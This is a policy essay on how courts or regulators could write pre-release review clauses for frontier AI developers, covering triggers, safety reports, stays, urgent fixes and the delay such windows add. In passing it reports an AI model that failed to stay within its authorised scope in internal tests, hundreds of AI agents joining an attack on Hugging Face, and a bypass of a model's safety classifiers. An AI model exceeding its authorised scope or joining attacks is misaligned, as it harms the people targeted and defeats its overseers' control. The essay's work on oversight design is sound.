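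On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. No law in force would have required OpenAI to cancel the launch over that result before any harm had occurred, although the EU's code forbids its signatories to release a model whose risks they have judged unacceptable. The reported trigger was again the company's own test. If OpenAI had judged the result acceptable, outsiders might have learned of the problem only from the system card.

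On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers embed independent evaluators in their companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged the same month to match the commitment. Evaluators who are in place while a model is being trained could prepare their tests months ahead, follow the model through its successive versions and see the results of internal tests, such as the one that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. This would largely remove the problem of the three-day window.

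It would leave other problems in place. The company would still decide whom to invite, and evaluators who depend on its goodwill for access have a reason to avoid conflict with it, as do FTC assessors hired by the company they assess. The evaluators' influence would also depend on whether they could publish their findings without permission, and on what would happen if the company refused their request for a delay.

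## How a release-triggered review clause for a frontier developer could be written

The earlier orders covered other kinds of product, but the courts and regulators that wrote them had to settle most of the questions that an order on frontier models would raise. The table compares five of those orders, one of them only a draft, with the launch ban that the FTC proposed for Meta in 2023 but has not adopted.

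| Part of the clause | Microsoft, Windows interfaces (2002) | Facebook (2020) | X (2022) | Launch ban proposed for Meta (2023) | IonQ draft order (2026) | Google ad auctions (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A large test release | New or modified product that uses personal data | The same | New or modified product, feature or service | Purchase of another foundry | A change Google has adopted |
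| Who learns of it | Software firms and other outside companies | Assessor and board committee, every quarter | No outsider automatically | Assessor | FTC, before the purchase | Plaintiffs and committee, periodically |
| What the company files | Interface documents | Privacy review, with a fuller statement for material risks | Short note, or a 14-item review | Evidence about the whole privacy programme | Standard merger form | Its announcement, or its reason for making none |
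| Review window | None fixed | None | None | No limit | Usually 30 days | None |
| Who reviews | Technical committee and government lawyers | The company, then the assessor | The company, then the assessor | Assessor | FTC staff | Technical committee and plaintiffs |
| Reviewer's power | Investigate, then go to court | Criticise; the FTC can demand documents | Criticise; the FTC can demand documents | Withhold the certificate | Demand documents, negotiate or sue | Challenge the disclosure |
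| Effect of silence | Release goes ahead | Launch goes ahead | Launch goes ahead | Launch waits | Purchase goes ahead | Change stands |

In all six cases the company is the first to decide whether the event has happened. Microsoft chose when to send out a large beta, and Meta decides whether it has "modified" a feature. Outsiders could see a Windows beta, and a foundry purchase is hard to hide, but they rarely notice a change in how a company uses data. With frontier models, customers see the launch, but they don't see when the developer weakens a filter or lets its own staff start using the model.

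The orders differ more in who sees the review before the launch. The FTC would have had IonQ's form before any purchase. Facebook's assessor sees a review in time only if the dates happen to allow it, and X's assessor usually does not see one until the next assessment. Except under the proposed Meta ban, a company that hears nothing may go ahead with the change. The merger timetable is the best model for a release clause because only it combines a filing about a specific event with a fixed period that an official can extend.

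### Choosing the event

Developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, but a reviewer needs a fixed version to examine. The obvious choice is the frozen release candidate, the version the developer has settled on, including its weights, filters and standing instructions. Microsoft's release candidates are the precedent. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that a model may change so much during a 20-business-day test that the version tested no longer resembles the one on sale. To guard against this, the monitor can record a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. But the developer still decides when to freeze the model, and may find a fault on day 15 that it has to repair.

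A trigger based on public release would have missed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were taking an internal test. A trigger based on first internal deployment would apply earlier, at the point where OpenAI's blocking alignment evaluation already applies. "First" is hard to define because researchers try many versions that they later abandon. An order could define it as the first use by staff outside the team that builds and tests the model. Outsiders cannot see this use, so the monitor would have to rely on access logs and on employees who report breaches. Even this trigger would not have covered agents still under test.

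Crossing a capability threshold is a more direct sign of danger. The EU's two-week notice depends on a computing-power threshold, and OpenAI's Critical rating depends on a capability threshold. But the developer usually writes the tests and sets the pass marks, and a long hold would give it a reason to rate its model lower. OpenAI would have been more tempted to keep Astra at High if a Critical rating had meant a two-month hold. Requiring only a notice when a model crosses a threshold therefore seems better.

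The remaining events concern models already on the market. State laws refer to a "substantial modification" without defining it. Removing a safeguard needs separate mention because it can change the product without changing the model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's June 2026 release. Claude Fable 5, the public product, was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 differed mainly in having classifiers, programs that detected requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and sent them to a weaker model. Switching off the classifiers would make Fable 5 close to Mythos 5.

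An invented clause could divide these five events into two groups.

> (1) The developer must notify the monitor within two business days after staff outside the development team start using a new model, or after a model crosses a capability threshold listed in this order. (2) The developer must file a safety report and wait 20 business days before it releases a new frontier model, substantially modifies a released one, or removes or weakens a safeguard that an earlier report relied on.

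The wait in paragraph 2 begins only after the developer has frozen the version it intends to release. The EU code gives twenty business days as an example of enough time for most tests. *Expanding External Access* suggests that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new methods, build the software a test needs or rerun tests that failed.

The trigger could come even earlier, before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government of planned frontier training runs and later, as risks grow, be required to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. The proposal assumes that this would add little work because companies already plan such runs carefully. That is plausible for a notice, and the EU rule already works in a similar way. A full safety argument would be harder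 to judge, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

### When an earlier review expires

A monitor's conclusion about one version may stop being true after an update. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes timing each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would review governance and security once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for fast-changing things such as configuration. A certificate would specify the model version, safety settings and means of access it covers, and would lapse or be downgraded after a material change.

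*R-BED* (2026) proposes that each assessment state in advance which conditions would invalidate it and what monitoring would detect them. It keeps calendar reviews alongside event triggers and does not call for rerunning every test continuously. These proposals are untested, and *R-BED* presents the benefit of its method for allocating monitoring as a hypothesis.

Customers also need to know about changes. A bank that has audited a chatbot for bias may find that the provider has since replaced the underlying model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) advises starting a new audit when the provider announces that it is retiring or redirecting a model, or when the model's technical fingerprint changes. This requires almost nothing from the developer, but a customer without access to the weights can miss a change that the provider does not announce.

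These proposals all depend on knowing which changes matter, but *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should require a new certificate.

### What the safety report contains

The EU's Model Report is the closest precedent for the filing, but the older orders have some features worth adding. A report under paragraph 2 could contain:

- the hash of the frozen version, and its differences from the last version the monitor reviewed
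- the results of every dangerous-capability test, including abandoned runs, with samples of the model's outputs
- the safeguards, the people who operate them and how quickly they must respond to an alarm
- any known safeguards the developer did not adopt, with reasons, as Facebook and X must record
- the full text of outside testers' reports
- the conditions under which the report's conclusions would no longer hold
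- the name of the person who decided to release the model, and any written objections with the replies to them

The last item comes from Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026). *Who Can Say No?* proposes that a named person be responsible for every consequential decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record, including the names of employees who objected, and the public would see a summary without those names. Objections would have to be recorded before the decision, because a record the company completes afterwards can show that somebody disagreed without showing that the disagreement could have changed anything.

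The report's main weakness is that the developer writes it and has usually chosen the tests. The monitor therefore needs access to the model itself and the freedom to run different tests, as AISI did with Astra. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. It would also bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to pay into a common fund, run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own reviewers directly. An order against one developer could not set up such a fund, but the agency could choose the monitor and the developer could pay the agency.

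The parties also need to know when the 20 days begin. If the monitor could repeatedly pause the count by asking for more documents, it could delay a model indefinitely without objecting to it.

> 3. The period starts when the monitor receives the report. The monitor may ask once for missing items within the first five business days, and the period pauses until the developer supplies them.

### Comment, stay or approval

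The monitor's power could take three forms. The mildest is a right to comment, which is roughly what Facebook's assessor and Astra's outside testers had. A developer that disagreed with the comments could still launch on time, but the right may be enough if the developer must publish the comments and its reply by launch day. In Astra's case, customers would then have had AISI's comparison with the previous model 25 days earlier, assuming AISI had finished its analysis.

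The strongest option is prior approval, which the FTC's proposal would have let Meta's assessor grant or refuse. It gives the most protection if the monitor is competent and adequately staffed, but an unjustified refusal would keep a useful model off the market.

A middle option is a stay, a temporary halt that the monitor can impose only for stated reasons. The Google judgment includes a small version, a two-week hold on new contract terms. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stronger one for AI. Their supervisor would take a concern to a named executive, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit for each step. At the end of that process, the supervisor could stop actions on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level or letting autonomous agents operate outside an isolated test environment. They consider an evaluator who works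 inside the company and has the right to publish, but cannot stop anything, to be only an auditor.

In June 2026, the US government restricted two frontier models without a settled procedure for doing so. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but disclosed no specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order, once Anthropic had trained a classifier to block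 the bypass.

Perez surveyed forty legal instruments on AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified when a stopped system could resume. A review clause that imposes a stay should therefore state the conditions for ending it.

> 4. Before the period ends, the monitor may extend it once, by up to ten business days. The monitor must state the risk, the evidence for it, and the test or repair that would resolve it. The developer may ask the court to end the extension. Any longer delay requires a court order.

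The last sentence is the weak point, because a monitor with a serious but incomplete finding would have ten days to turn it into a case that a judge could follow. The monitor's findings should therefore be admissible in court, as the Google committee's are and the Microsoft committee's were not.

### Silence and urgent fixes

If each release needed the reviewer's approval, an overworked or deadlocked reviewer could block a company's releases without giving a reason, as the FTC's 1–1 vote on IonQ would have done under such a rule. If releases can go ahead unless the reviewer objects, an understaffed reviewer puts little pressure on the developer. Publicity can reduce that problem without giving the reviewer a veto.

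> 5. If the period ends without an extension, the developer may release the version it filed. On the day of release, the monitor must state publicly whether it completed its review.

Customers could then tell whether the monitor had examined a model or had not had time to. The developer would also have some reason to help the monitor finish, unless the monitor seemed likely to find something embarrassing.

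Some changes, such as fixes for known bypasses, should not have to wait. If the clause had applied to Anthropic in June 2026, a 20-day hold on the new classifier would have kept the known bypass open. A developer should also never need permission to withdraw a model.

> 6. The developer may at any time withdraw a model, return to a version that the monitor has reviewed, or release a fix for an urgent security flaw. The fix may not include other changes, and the developer must file a report on it within three business days.

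A company could abuse this exception by calling an ordinary update a security fix. The ban on including other changes makes that harder. But retraining a model to refuse one kind of request can alter its answers to others, so the three-day report would have to include a rerun of the main tests.

### Approving changes in advance: medical software

Like frontier developers, makers of medical devices that use AI may change their products often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally has to authorise a medical device again before its maker introduces a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Makers of AI software want to retrain it regularly, so they could need repeated authorisation. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that they can therefore submit a "predetermined change control plan"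 with the device. The guidance is not binding, but an Act of Congress allows the agency to approve such plans.

The earlier FDA (2024) version describes the plan's three parts in detail. Suppose a company sells software that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer.

1. The description of modifications lists what the company intends to change. It might retrain the software every year on new photographs and make it work with more types of camera.
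2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect the photographs, retrain the software, test it and inform doctors of the update. It includes pass marks set in advance, for example that the software must catch at least 95% of melanomas in photographs it has not seen before.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. Photographs from a new camera might, for instance, give worse results for patients with darker skin, and the company would explain how it would detect and correct this.

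The FDA reviews the plan with the device. After that, the company can make the listed changes without a new application as long as it follows the protocol and documents its work. If the retrained software caught only 93% of melanomas, the company could not release it under the plan. A company that departs from its plan will probably need a new authorisation, and the FDA can take the company to court or seize the product.

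A frontier developer could attach a similar plan to its safety report. The plan might list monthly retraining to stop the model from refusing harmless questions, provided that the model's score on each hacking test rises by no more than two percentage points. The monitor would review the plan once instead of a dozen updates a year.

The FDA's predetermined change control plans suit narrow products better than general ones. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. Unlike a skin-cancer tool, which has one use, a frontier model has thousands, and its developer often learns what a round of training improved only after it ends. A similar plan could therefore cover routine updates to a frontier model, but probably not a new model that is generally more capable.

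### Screening changes by their effect: nuclear plants

US nuclear regulation has a list of criteria for judging changes that nobody planned in advance. Before licensing a plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews a safety analysis report in which the operator describes the plant and the accidents it might suffer. Under 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator may later alter the plant without asking the NRC unless the change affects the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. The left-hand column below paraphrases the criteria, and the right-hand column gives a possible equivalent for AI models.

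| A plant needs NRC approval if the change would: | A developer would need a new review if the change would: |
|---|---|
| More than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already in the report | Make a known kind of harmful behaviour more than minimally more frequent |
| More than minimally increase the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions | Make a filter or monitoring system fail more often |
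| More than minimally increase the consequences of an accident already in the report | Increase the damage that known harmful behaviour could do |
| More than minimally increase the consequences of a malfunction of safety equipment | Increase the damage that could follow when a filter or monitoring system fails |
| Make a different type of accident possible | Make a kind of harm possible that the report did not consider |
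| Make a malfunction with a different result possible | Let a safeguard fail with a result the report did not consider |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Exceed or alter a limit on which the report relied, such as the number of agents working together |
| Depart from the report's method of evaluation | Change the tests or pass marks behind the report's conclusions |

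The last criterion would fill an important gap. OpenAI needed no outsider's agreement when it replaced some of its biology tests for Astra. A nuclear plant operator needs approval to change a method of evaluation unless the results are essentially the same or more cautious, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. *Auditing a Moving Target* gives a practical reason for similar care. If an auditor alters the test while the provider alters the model, no one can tell from a different result which change caused it.

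The rule's definition of a change also covers removals and changes to procedures, including any response times that the safety report assumes. By analogy, suppose a developer's report relied on staff investigating every alarm within 30 minutes. If the developer cut the night shift and the response time rose to eight hours, it would have changed a safeguard even if the model stayed the same.

The operator applies the criteria itself. It must write down why a change needs no approval, keep records of changes to the plant for as long as it holds the licence, and send the NRC brief descriptions of its changes at least every 24 months. A frontier developer would need to report much more often, because OpenAI released models on about ten days a year.

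> 7. A change is a substantial modification if it meets any of the eight tests annexed to this order, unless it follows a change plan that the monitor has approved. The developer must record its reasons for exempting any other change and send the monitor a monthly list of exempt changes.

The word "minimal" will cause arguments. The test in the older nuclear rule was whether a change raised an "unreviewed safety question". According to NRC (1999), the agency's staff proposed deleting that term and allowing minimal increases in risk, and the present rule does both. Nuclear engineers can compare a change with a list of analysed accidents, while AI developers have test scores that vary from run to run and may not predict behaviour outside the test. The first few safety reports under an order would therefore have to state, for each test, how much change counts as minimal.

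### Four changes under the clause

Suppose a developer has a model on the market that the monitor has reviewed.

The developer first trains a smaller, cheaper model to imitate the original. If the change plan listed this step and the new model stays within every limit in the plan, the developer can release it at once. But smaller models can be easier to trick. If malicious instructions hidden in web pages succeeded against the new model 6% of the time, versus 2% for the original, it would exceed the plan's limit and need a full report.

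Next, the developer retrains the original model to answer more medical questions. Its rate of refusing requests for help with biological weapons falls from 99% to 98.8%, which is within the half-point variation normally seen between runs of the test. The developer records this and releases the update. Had the rate fallen to 95%, the model would be letting through five times as many dangerous requests, and the developer would have to file a report and wait.

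Then the developer offers customers a setting in which 100 copies of the model work together for a week with internet access. The weights have not changed, so California's law arguably does not require a new transparency report. Under the eight tests, cooperation between copies could create a kind of harm that the first report had not considered, as it did when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The developer would have to file a report unless its original testing had covered groups of that size.

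Finally, a researcher publishes a way around the hacking filter. The developer trains a better filter overnight and releases it under the exception for urgent fixes, then files its report three days later. If the same update also doubled the number of copies that customers could run, the developer would have breached the order.

### Objections

A developer could divide a large change into small ones. Suppose the limit for a minimal increase on a hacking test is two points, and the developer makes ten updates that each add one point. If it compares each update with the one before, none exceeds the limit, although the model's score rises by ten points in total. If it compares each with the last version the monitor reviewed, the third update needs a report. The FDA uses a similar fixed baseline when a maker compares a new device with an earlier one that had a change plan. The maker must use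 the version from before any changes under the plan. The nuclear rule seems weaker, because it treats the safety report as including changes the operator has already made on its own authority.

Frequent reports can also turn into routine form-filling. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies optimise for whatever a standard measures. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that annual audits go out of date quickly at frontier developers, while frequent ones burden staff. Exempting minor changes helps with both problems, because the monitor can spend its time on a few reports and choose some of its tests without warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. If a monitor's reports had changed nothing in two years, the developer might be very careful, or nobody might be using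 the reports.

Developers will reasonably worry about trade secrets. A safety report could reveal training methods to competitors or weak points to criminals, and copies held by the monitor would attract hackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public would receive a summary that the auditor had certified as fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about what to remove. Illinois's audit law lets developers keep unredacted documents on their premises. Google's committee was still discussing access to algorithms months after its appointment, so an order should include the access agreement rather than leave it to later negotiation. Disagreement over publication will continue. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters exclusive about a dispute over what to make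 public, which was behind the industry's own call for independent reviews.

The hardest objection is that the monitor would become a licensing authority in practice. Paragraph 4 lets it extend the review by only ten days, but a developer with a launch planned might accept almost any demand to avoid that delay. The monitor also has a personal reason to extend the review, because the public will blame it for approving a model that causes harm but will hardly notice if a useful model arrives two weeks late. Requiring written reasons and allowing an appeal to the court reduces this pressure but does not remove it. X complained that FTC staff pressed its assessor for particular findings, so another safeguard could be to publish any instructions the agency gives the monitor.

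The opposite failure is at least as likely. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a developer may negotiate triggers that never apply to anything it does. They also point to the Swiss financial regulator, which raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A monitor that never extends a period may give customers too much confidence.

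### Where such an order could come from

The most obvious source of such a clause is the FTC. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, in an inquiry it had opened over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the agency is looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers.

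In October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, and on 26 October it required Anthropic executives to testify (Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026)). The subjects include security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Anthropic warned in its stock market listing documents that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. By early November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company and had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith (2026), *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

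If the FTC found a violation, it could offer a consent order like those it negotiated with Facebook and Twitter. The remedy would have to be reasonably related to the violation. If a company had falsely told customers that it tested every model thoroughly, requiring it to review each model before release would fit closely. Requiring it to wait for an outsider's review would be harder to justify for a first violation, and the agency's present leadership, which has already set aside the Rytr order, seems unlikely to ask for it. A more realistic order would require the company's own review and an assessor, with no waiting period.

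State governments are another possible source of such a clause. On 14 October eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it advertised ChatGPT as safe although the product's design put children and other vulnerable people at serious risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Such cases can end in settlements like Meta's with 29 states, which provides for an independent auditor. A settlement with OpenAI would probably cover changes that affect young users and leave out hacking or biological weapons. Unless the states negotiated together, OpenAI could face several different triggers for the same update.

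An order against one or two companies would leave their competitors free to release models without waiting. Legislation could cover them all, but the federal government has so far avoided a general waiting period. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, expressly declines to authorise mandatory preclearance of new models, according to Perez. A court or the FTC could still agree a waiting period with a particular company, since their powers come from other laws. A House bill introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, includes independent evaluation and reporting in its full title.

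A developer could also accept the clause by contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators will need a written agreement anyway, to which the parties could add a power to stop a release. They expect a law would eventually have to replace the contract. OpenAI has already delayed one release without an order. In June 2026 it held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, and released it in July.

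## How much delay a review window would add

A 30-day review window may delay a release by less than 30 days, because a reviewer can test the model while the developer spends the last weeks before launch strengthening safeguards, preparing servers and writing documents. The window delays the release only if it outlasts that other work.

### The basic calculation

Count the days from any convenient starting point. Let *c* be the day on which the developer files its frozen release candidate, *W* the length of the review window in days, and *t* the day on which the developer had planned to release the model. The window closes on day c + W, so:

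added delay = max(0, c + W − t)

"Max" means the larger of the two numbers. It is needed because a window that closes before the planned release date does not bring the release forward. A developer that files on day 10 and plans to release on day 30 has 20 days of slack, which gives the following results.

| Window | Closes on | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Day 24 | None |
| 28 days (20 business days) | Day 38 | 8 days |
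| 30 days | Day 40 | 10 days |
| 42 days (20 business days plus a ten-business-day extension) | Day 52 | 22 days |
| 60 days | Day 70 | 40 days |

Once the review window is longer than the slack, each extra day of review adds a day of delay. In this example, doubling the window from 30 to 60 days quadruples the delay, from 10 days to 40.

Outsiders rarely know how much time a developer leaves between freezing a model and releasing it. OpenAI rolled out Astra 27 days after warning that it might be Critical. A 30-day review window starting at the freeze would have added three days if OpenAI had frozen the model on the day of the warning, but 27 days if it had frozen the model three days before the rollout.

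A developer can create slack by freezing its models earlier, but this has a drawback that the formula leaves out. If a company that normally adjusts a model until three days before launch stops 20 days before instead, its customers get a model that lacks 17 days of improvements, even if the launch date stays the same.

The formula also assumes that the filing is complete. The clause sketched in the previous section pauses the count while the developer supplies missing items, so a developer that takes six days to find a missing test result adds six days to *c*.

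### When a fix restarts the window

The monitor approves or comments on one frozen version. If the developer repairs a fault found during the window, the version changes, and a strict order would require a new window. Let *p* be the probability that a window ends in such a change. Every release needs one window, a fraction *p* need a second, a fraction *p*² need a third, and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − p) windows. The expected review time is therefore W/(1 − p), where W is the length of the window. With a 30-day window, that is 40 days if *p* is 0.25 and 60 days if *p* is 0.5.

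Three-quarters of releases would finish review in 30 days, nearly a fifth would need 60, and about one in 16 would need 90 or more. A developer planning a launch might care more about those long reviews than about the 40-day average.

The spread also causes delays when the window is short. With a 14-day window, 20 days of slack and the same one-in-four chance of a restart, a quarter of the releases would need at least a second window and miss their planned date. The average delay across all releases would be about three days, even though the average review takes less than 19 days.

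The W/(1 − p) formula rests on four assumptions, and changing them changes the 40-day figure:

- Every version is equally likely to need a change. The chance would probably fall after the first repair, although a repair can introduce a new fault.
- The change always comes on the last day. If it came halfway through, the average would be 35 days.
- The repair takes no time. If each one took ten days, the average would be 43 days.
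- The new window is as long as the original. If the monitor needed only ten days to check a repaired version, the average would be about 33 days.

The drafter of an order controls only the last of these. A short window for repaired versions also makes developers less reluctant to fix a fault late in the review, because admitting it would otherwise delay them another 30 days.

### One developer's releases

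Anthropic released Claude models on eight days between 9 June and 9 November 2026. The right-hand column of the table assumes that it filed each model 30 days before the actual release, so a 30-day window alone would have caused no delay. It also assumes that the monitor had a single team, which reviewed the models in order and took 30 days for each.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous release | Days late with one review team |
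|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | – | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 21 | 9 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 24 | 15 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 39 | 6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 | 15 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 6 | 39 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 9 | 60 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 33 | 57 |

The average gap was about 22 days. Dividing the window length by this gap gives the average number of reviews open at once, which is 1.4 for a 30-day window and 2.7 for a 60-day window. But three 30-day windows would have been open together from 7 to 22 September, and none in the last week of July. A monitor with enough staff for the average would have fallen behind in September.

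The delays in the right-hand column would occur only if Anthropic needed the monitor's approval. If Anthropic could have gone ahead when the monitor had not responded, all eight models would have come out on time, but the team would have finished reviewing only Fable 5 by release day.

The order's definition of a model also affects the workload. The table counts each Fable model and its Mythos counterpart as one. Counting them separately would raise filings from eight to 11. Sonnet and Haiku are Anthropic's smaller, cheaper lines. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cybersecurity tasks than Opus models. If an approved change plan had exempted the three Sonnet and Haiku releases, only five filings would have remained. The single team would then have finished every review on time except the one for Opus 5.5, which would have been nine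 days late.

That is a strong argument for exempting minor models, and the exemption probably matters more than whether the window lasts 20 days or 30. The monitor would still need to check some exempt models, since smaller models can be easier to trick.

### How long other reviews take

Official review periods often understate the time a company waits. In a 510(k) review, a medical-device maker shows the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency aims to decide within 90 days, but it does not count the time the maker takes to answer requests for more information, which can be up to 180 days. A review can therefore last 270 days without the FDA missing its target. The agency and the industry have also agreed on a goal of 112 days for the average total time, including the maker's share, for fiscal years 2025 to 2027.

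The gap between the legal waiting period and the actual wait is wider for mergers. IonQ and SkyWater waited about six months, although the initial period is 30 days. The law firm Dechert, which tracks extended US merger investigations, found that they typically took around a year in the early 2020s. This is partly because companies often agree to wait longer than the law requires so that they can negotiate.

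Both procedures let the reviewer pause the review period by asking questions. Under the limits in the previous section's clause, the longest wait without a court order would be 42 days, plus the time the developer took to supply missing items. Without such limits, a 30-day window could easily become 90 days. At Anthropic's recent release rate, a 90-day window would mean four reviews open at any time, and many models would reach customers after a competitor had already released something better.

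### Delayed sales and delayed research

A review window before public release postpones sales but lets research continue. If every model comes out ten days late, the gaps between models stay the same, so customers are always ten days behind instead of falling further behind with each release.

The delay can build up if the order also restricts internal use, because developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent several weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the speed-up to AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

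Anthropic is testing a restriction on how it uses new models that advance the frontier. For 14 days after it finishes training such a model, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for security and safety research during that period if it has judged the model safe for internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Dario Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.

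The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which begins to approach the "extra year or two" that Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), said could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment.

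Those totals assume that all work on the next model stops during each wait, but in practice researchers would carry on with the previous model. If the new model made them 25% faster, they would make a fifth less progress on each day they waited for it. A 14-day wait would then set research back by about three days, and a 90-day wait by 18. Both this delay and the restriction's effect on safety would grow as AI did more of the research.

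Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. This delays the model's development, not just its sale. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

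### What a 30-day delay costs

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, the best score rises by about 1.2 points in 30 days. The 90% confidence interval for a single model, OpenAI's o1, is almost three points wide, so the index could not reliably distinguish two models 30 days apart.

The commercial cost may be much larger, because rival models are close together. The median model to top the index has led it for seven weeks. If a 30-day review delayed such a model while its competitors kept to their dates, it would lead for 19 days instead of 49, and a model that would have led for less than 30 days would never lead. Even o1, which had the second-longest lead after GPT-4, stayed on top for only a little over three months, The Decoder reported.

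If only one company had to wait, its competitors could release new models in the meantime. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists six models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba in the nine days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. With a 30-day delay, Fable 5.2 would have come out on 9 December, when all six were already on sale. It might still have been the strongest, since it topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another ranking that combines many tests, with a score of 65 (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). But some customers would have chosen another model by then, and Anthropic would have gone public on 19 November without its new flagship.

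A rule that applied to every developer would largely preserve the order of releases, but it would favour companies that freeze their models early and companies outside the country that made the rule. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A 30-day wait is about a seventh of the average gap and a quarter of the smallest. The wait would not slow American research because it would postpone only sales, although Chinese developers might win some customers in the meantime. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

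A delay also costs users money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. A firm spending $100,000 a month on Opus 5 would therefore miss about $40,000 in savings if a review delayed the release by 30 days.

A newer model can also be safer. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond its instructions. If those results are right, a hold would have kept customers on a riskier model for longer. But a developer's own comparison with its older models can miss things, as AISI's supply-chain tests of Astra showed.

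### What the delay could buy

The best argument for a review window is that a release can cause harm that nobody can undo. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from sale in June, but withdrawing a model does not recover data that criminals have already stolen with its help. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using it. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for such models, and an order could reasonably give them a longer window.

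A review window would also give firms time to fix faults. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei's September essay proposed using a slower pace of development to improve operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. A 30-day window would mostly help with testing, because it is long enough to rerun a failed test or retrain a filter. Gaining a better understanding of how models work would take much longer.

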